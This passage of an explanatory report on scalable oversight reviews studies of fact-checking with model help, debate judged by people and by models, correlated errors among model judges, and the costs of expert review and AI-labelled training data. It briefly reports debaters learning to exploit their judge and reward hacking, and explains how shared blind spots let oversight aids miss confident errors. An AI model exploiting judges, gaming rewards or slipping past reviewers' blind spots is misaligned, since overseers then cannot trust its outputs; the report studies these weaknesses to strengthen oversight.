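In 72 cases, participants were right even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. A second experiment let people check a model's long answers online. Their research made them more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not the model had also given them a research plan.

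*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from showing both sides. Participants judged answers, half of which were wrong. When they saw only an explanation in favour of an answer, a large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when they saw points for and against the answer.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

Google DeepMind uses "human-AI complementarity" to mean people and models making up for each other's weaknesses. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested one such arrangement with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters recruited online, who were not expert fact-checkers, judged whether each sentence was accurate. A model also judged each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web for evidence and giving a verdict. The researchers ran the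 model 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, people decided instead.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| Model when confident, otherwise people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

The combination works because people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the model had low confidence, with 71.3% correct compared with 60.5% for the model. Referring an X-ray to a specialist who is better at reading that kind of X-ray works for the same reason.

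Jain and colleagues also tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, but only one significantly improved people's accuracy. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the model's reasoning and verdict. When the model's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict scored 84–86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

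The last two points of accuracy in the table may come partly from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because they had opened that experiment to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The best aid for a novice may therefore be useless or harmful to an expert. This is a problem for sandwiching, which uses novices as stand-ins.

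The method also misses errors the model makes with confidence. Based on the reported percentages, the model made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person saw. These account for roughly three-quarters of the errors that remain in the best arrangement. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

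### Debates with human judges

Jain and colleagues' experiment included a simple debate, in which participants read one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The debate didn't mislead them when the model was wrong, but it didn't help when the model was right, and these participants did significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence. They may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other aid. The model also had no training in arguing both sides.

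Jain and colleagues report that earlier studies found debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. But a model in use is normally right more than half the time, so even if debate works better than consultancy, it may not work better than simply trusting the model.

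*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptics who had initially misjudged claims.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across several experiments and asked each about one of ten little-known scientific or technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short exchange with arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed about the same after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

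The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below chance, so even random answers afterwards would have raised it to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the final score at about 47% to 67%. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, clearly above chance. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help. Judges who were at least 75% confident were still wrong 26% of the time. A hospital or chemical plant would need far better results before relying on a debate to catch a rare, severe error.

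### Debates with model judges

A developer who wants to train on millions of debates can't pay people to judge them all, so many experiments use weaker models as judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several such judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Voting among models didn't significantly help, and forcing three copies of the same model to reach a consensus made them less accurate.

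In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, models instructed to imitate people with particular beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 69.8% for models without those instructions and 70.1% for human judges. A model's accuracy as a judge evidently depends a lot on the model, the instructions and the subject.

Debate may still be useful as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from a model, and other work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. At a fixed gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

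### Shared blind spots

If the critic, the debaters and the model that wrote the safety analysis were all trained on similar text, they may all make the same mistake about solvents. The engineer would then read a critique that lists no problems and feel more confident in the analysis than she would have without the critique. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail in the same ones.

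There is a good deal of evidence that models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

Using another company's model as the critic may do little to avoid shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), model judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, counting each judge's vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models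 with another type of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed with each other or followed unwritten conventions.

There is also evidence that a model can help people check the work of a similar model. OpenAI's critic models found errors in training data for OpenAI's own chatbot, and some of Recchia and colleagues' participants exposed a model's mistakes by questioning that same model. A model can evidently write something false and still help someone notice the error when asked about it in another way. Diversity still mattered when Carro and colleagues' model judges discussed their answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied judges, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. In the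 uniform panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true in the varied panels.

Models seem to share some blind spots, so an aid will probably catch some of a model's errors but miss many of the ones that matter most, those that also look right to the expert. Outside evidence is less exposed to this problem than a critique or a debate, because a data sheet for the solvent doesn't depend on any model's output. But a model still selects what to search for and which passages to show, so the engineer should sometimes do her own search.

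Wen and colleagues criticize most studies of such aids for not testing them on subtle, misleading errors. A developer could run that test by planting real errors from work that experts had previously approved, then comparing how many errors reviewers catch with and without the aid.

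## What expert involvement costs

Experts' time is expensive, and search results, critiques and debates are all meant to get more out of each hour. The organisation has to find qualified people, pay them, and teach them to apply the same standard. When experts disagree, it pays two or three of them for one judgement. Review also delays outputs, and someone has to deal with the harmless ones that a reviewer stops. Physicians who spend time labelling have less time for patients.

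### What experts earn

Laboratories often hire experts through intermediaries. One, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour there, and a trained video editor took a job that paid up to $45. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

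Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, and over $4 million a day in total, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor is recruiting, so it has an interest in quoting high figures, and rates vary widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs for 4 December 2026, puts typical advertised pay in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst.

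The large laboratories don't appear to publish what they spend on expert judgement, but a rough comparison is possible. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about $49 million a day, 12 times what Mercor says it pays all its contractors each day across all clients. Mercor has competitors, so the industry's total spending on experts is higher. A shortage of qualified people may limit a rich laboratory more than their pay does. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though this is also a vendor's claim.

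Supervising the experts also costs money. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because the company has caught some of them using AI to write their critiques of AI output. A developer who doesn't check for this may pay expert rates for AI-generated feedback.

### The price of 3,936 labels

The pathologist who judged 3,936 synthetic cell images gave each one a single accept-or-reject label. The study doesn't report how long this took. If we assume 20 seconds per image and $150 an hour, it would have taken about 22 hours and cost about $3,300.

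Having a second pathologist review every image doubles the expert time required. If the two disagree on 20% of the images, resolving those 787 disagreements at one minute each takes a third pathologist another 13 hours.

| Arrangement | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per image | 22 | $3,300 |
| One rating, plus a second look at the 1,484 accepted images | 30 | $4,500 |
| Two ratings per image | 44 | $6,600 |
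| Two ratings, and a third expert settles disagreements | 57 | $8,500 |

Rechecking only the accepted images is a cheap way to keep bad ones out, but it can only change acceptances to rejections. If three pathologists each need four hours to learn the seven criteria, training them adds $1,800.

Whether a second opinion is worth getting depends on how the labels will be used. Occasional careless verdicts barely harm a reward model, so the second pathologist's 22 hours might be better spent on 3,936 new images. One wrong label can matter a great deal in a test set, or for a criterion where failing it is enough to reject an answer. More labels also bring diminishing returns, since the first tenth of the pathologist's labels made a large difference.

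### What it costs to catch one harmful output

A developer pays for a training label once, but pays a reviewer for as long as the model is in use. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer earns $150 an hour, takes three minutes per output and catches 70% of the harmful ones she reads. An automatic score ranks the outputs by risk, and the riskiest fifth contains 40 of the 50 harmful ones.

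| Outputs reviewed | Harmful outputs among them | Caught | Cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 | 35 | $75,000 | $2,140 |
| The riskiest 2,000 | 40 | 28 | $15,000 | $540 |
| The other 8,000 | 10 | 7 | $60,000 | $8,570 |

If each harmful output does $5,000 of damage, extending expert review from the riskiest fifth of outputs to all of them loses $25,000. Reviewing the riskiest fifth costs $15,000 and makes 28 of the 35 catches. Reviewing the rest costs another $60,000 and makes the other seven, which prevent $35,000 of damage. An organisation that looks only at the average cost of full review, $2,140 per catch, would miss this loss.

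The cost of each additional catch (the marginal cost) should therefore decide how much the organisation reviews. If each harmful output does $50,000 of damage, the last seven catches prevent $350,000 of damage, and the organisation should review everything. This applies the referral rule to a whole batch instead of a single case.

The $8,570 cost per catch is an average over 8,000 outputs that vary in risk. Suppose the next-riskiest 2,000 contain seven of the ten remaining harmful outputs and the last 6,000 contain three. Each catch then costs about $3,060 in the first group and $21,400 in the second. If each harmful output would cause $10,000 of damage, the organisation should review only the riskiest 4,000 outputs.

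It should also consider other uses for the money. A second reviewer could reread the riskiest 2,000 outputs for $15,000. If she caught 70% of the 12 harmful ones the first reviewer missed, she would find about eight, more than reviewing the other 8,000 outputs would find at four times the price. She would probably miss many of the 12 too, but catching about 15% of them would be enough to make her review cheaper per harmful output found.

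The calculation so far leaves out several costs:

- **False alarms.** If the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of harmless outputs and each mistake costs $100 in delay and rewriting, the 8,000 low-risk outputs produce about 160 false alarms. The cost per additional catch rises from $8,570 to about $10,900.
- **Delay.** Full review takes 500 hours, or about 12 weeks for one person working full time. Review of the riskiest fifth takes two and a half weeks.
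- **Fatigue.** If reading all 10,000 outputs lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 55%, she catches 27 or 28 harmful outputs. She would have caught as many by reading only the riskiest fifth, so the extra $60,000 buys nothing.
- **Other work.** At 20 minutes per appointment, a physician could see 1,500 patients in 500 hours. Her pay understates this loss if the clinic can't find anyone to replace her.

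Review can also save an expert's time, as it apparently did for the physicians who oversaw g-AMIE instead of interviewing patients themselves. Expert involvement should be compared with how the organisation would do the work without the model.

Each catch costs more as the model improves. If only one output in 10,000 is harmful, full review still costs $75,000 but catches 0.7 harmful outputs on average, so each catch costs about $107,000. That may be a fair price for preventing a death. For lesser harms, the organisation would do better to improve the risk score so that the reviewer reads fewer outputs.

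### Asking experts only about uncertain cases

Active learning reduces the cost of training labels. The developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses it to choose which examples an expert should label next, retrains it with the new labels, and repeats. The expert usually labels the examples the model is least certain about, because a label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model little.

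In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied this to workplace and road safety. They collected 3,006 photographs of traffic, building sites and warehouses, and paired each with five sets of safety rules. For each pair, a model that reads images and text had to decide whether the scene complied with the rules, violated them, or was unrelated to them. They asked the model twice, with different wording each time. If the two answers differed or the model's confidence was low, a person supplied the label. Otherwise the model's answer became the training label, with less weight if the example didn't resemble human-labelled ones with the same answer.

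| Setting | Human labels, full labelling | Human labels, active learning | Accuracy, full labelling | Accuracy, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4,035 | 1,054 | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Construction | 3,995 | 1,362 | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| Warehouse | 4,000 | 1,246 | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Active learning needed 66% to 74% fewer human labels for training, but tuning and testing the model took another 1,000 human labels in each setting. Counting these, the reduction for traffic falls from 74% to 59%. The warehouse result is also odd, because a model trained on 4,000 human labels should hardly do worse than one trained on 1,246 plus its own guesses. Ng and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small differences in the other rows may mean little.

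The more important gap is that the results don't show how many violations each model missed. They include only accuracy and the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the three possible answers. In the traffic test, accuracy fell by just two pairs out of 500 with active learning. The model trained that way could have missed eight more violations and judged six more harmless scenes correctly, and the drop in accuracy would be the same.

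The model may miss violations because of how its training labels were produced. In the last two rounds for traffic, people labelled 65 pairs, while the number of labels supplied by the model grew by 1,935. If the model was confident that a dangerous scene complied with the rules, nobody corrected it, and the mistake became training data.

Violations made up about 16% of all pairs because the researchers searched photo libraries for them. A camera on a well-run building site would record far fewer, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles rare hazards.

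### When the model is confidently wrong

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem with a simple classifier that has learned a misleading pattern. Such a model can be wrong with high confidence about a whole region of cases, and active learning based on uncertainty will not select those cases for expert review. For example, a model might learn to classify workers in hard hats as safe. It would then confidently misclassify a photograph of a man in a hard hat under a hanging load, and no safety inspector would see the photograph.

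In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a small language model to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set contained 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, to imitate the common situation in which developers find their first examples by searching for a kind they already know about. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, in ten rounds. They repeated the experiment 25 times and counted how much of the hate speech against the other religious groups the final model found.

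| How the method chose comments to label | Hate speech found, groups missing from the starting set | Hate speech found, Muslims | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| At random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least like those already labelled | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Having people label the comments the model was least certain about worked much worse than having them label comments chosen at random. The model classified hate speech against Jews or Hindus as harmless with high confidence, so this method rarely selected it. The most successful method, discriminative active learning, doesn't use the model's confidence. It trains another model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments least like those people have already labelled.

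Much of this was not visible in the overall score, F1. A variant of discriminative active learning scored highest, at 0.18. Neither random choice nor the original version scored significantly lower, though the original found three times as much of the missing hate speech as random choice did. A developer who compared only F1 scores might have settled for random choice.

Results depend heavily on the task. When Silcock and Löwe left sport out of the starting set of news articles, every active method found 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random choice. Sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have labels. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) found that methods that seek variety beat ordinary uncertainty-based ones when some categories are much rarer than others. An uncertainty-based method that corrected the model's confidence did as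 well as the methods that seek variety.

Medical hazards may be more like the hate speech than the sports articles, since a dangerous answer can look much like a safe one. A pharmacist who starts with examples of overdoses could end up with a model that recognises overdoses but is confidently wrong about drug interactions. Variety alone does not solve the problem, since even the best method in the hate speech test was wrong about more than four-fifths of the comments it flagged.

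### Letting a model label the easy comparisons

Developers can save money on preference data in a similar way. AI feedback, in which a model judges which of two answers is better, costs a tiny fraction of an expert's fee. Developers can use it for every comparison or keep people for the hard ones, an approach some researchers called "hybrid preferences" in 2024.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label all the comparisons and trained a reward model on its labels. For each pair they then calculated:

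gap = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the answer it rejected

A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A gap near or below zero means GPT-4o may have mislabeled the pair, and people label a batch of these pairs. The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without human review, because they are very likely to be wrong. The reward model then trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and the most trustworthy GPT-4o labels, and the cycle repeats.

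The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on a dataset about helpful and harmless chatbot answers after people labelled 6% of the comparisons, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on a dataset of summaries after they labelled 7%. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on each kind of label and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Wins against the starting model, chatbot answers | Wins against the starting model, summaries |
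|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, training with GPT-4o's labels alone did one percentage point worse than training with human labels, a difference that could be chance. For chatbot answers, it did 6.5 points worse and left the model no better than before training. AI feedback is evidently good value for some tasks and a poor substitute for human labels on others, and a developer needs some human labels to find out which.

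However, Xu and colleagues considered many of the original human labels in this study to be mistakes. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed those that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for the chatbot answers and 20% for the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the truth throughout. This required all the original human labels, so the experiment only simulates the saving. It also gives an advantage to a method that relies on a reward model, because another reward model was already used to reverse the labels it predicted incorrectly.

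Reversing the labels improved the trained models on average, but it could be disastrous when a hazard is rare. Suppose most raters prefer well-written answers, but one careful rater rejects a well-written answer because the dose in it is lethal. A reward model may well follow the general pattern and score the lethal answer higher, and the procedure would then reverse her label.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined people and models on a larger scale. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked comparisons over about nine months, and language models labelled many more, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. To test the labels, Liu and colleagues relabelled human-checked pairs under different arrangements and measured how often each reproduced the original verdict.

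| Who labelled the pairs again | Agreement, objective questions | Agreement, subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| Models guided by the most relevant human labels | 93% | 84% |

Guided models agreed with the original verdicts more often than unaided people did. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the unaided people, because the original annotators could use search engines and language models.

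Liu and colleagues also offer a budget formula:

total cost ≈ human labels × price + guided model labels × price + automatically filtered pairs × price

One example assumes prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided model label and $0.01 per filtered pair. It allocates $25,000 of a $50,000 budget to 50,000 human labels, and the rest to 500,000 guided model labels plus several million filtered pairs. But the model labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000, leaving nothing for the filtered pairs.

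A bigger problem for safety-critical work is that expert labels cost more than $0.50 each. Liu and colleagues' human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 each and took between ten seconds and five minutes, but they say they were not paying for expert annotation. A physician paid $150 an hour costs $2.50 a minute, so 50,000 labels at one minute per pair would cost $125,000. That creates a much stronger incentive to let models do the labelling.

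### What the savings leave unmeasured

All these studies measure average quality, which errors on rare hazards barely affect. An accuracy of 89.6% is compatible with getting all the dangerous cases right or all of them wrong.

Expert judgments are also an imperfect standard. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for online shops that sends each labelling task to a fast model, a slower model that reasons first, or a person. The paper treats the person's answer as correct but acknowledges that people can be inconsistent. Mistakes in product listings may do little harm, but if medical reviewers all miss the same kind of error, sending them the hard cases will not reveal it.

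A developer can spend part of the savings on protection against these losses. Experts could label every comparison in categories known to be dangerous, such as children's doses, however confident the model is. They could also check a random sample of the model's labels. At 20 seconds each, 300 checks cost about $250, and if none reveals a dangerous mistake, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 1%.

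The chatbot dataset that Xu and colleagues used has about 161,000 comparisons. If experts took a minute for each and were paid $150 an hour, labeling all of them would cost about $400,000, and labeling 6% would cost about $24,000. To support a claim that fewer than one label in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, experts would have to check 30,000 random labels and find no such mistake. That would cost another $75,000, about three times as much as labeling the 6%.
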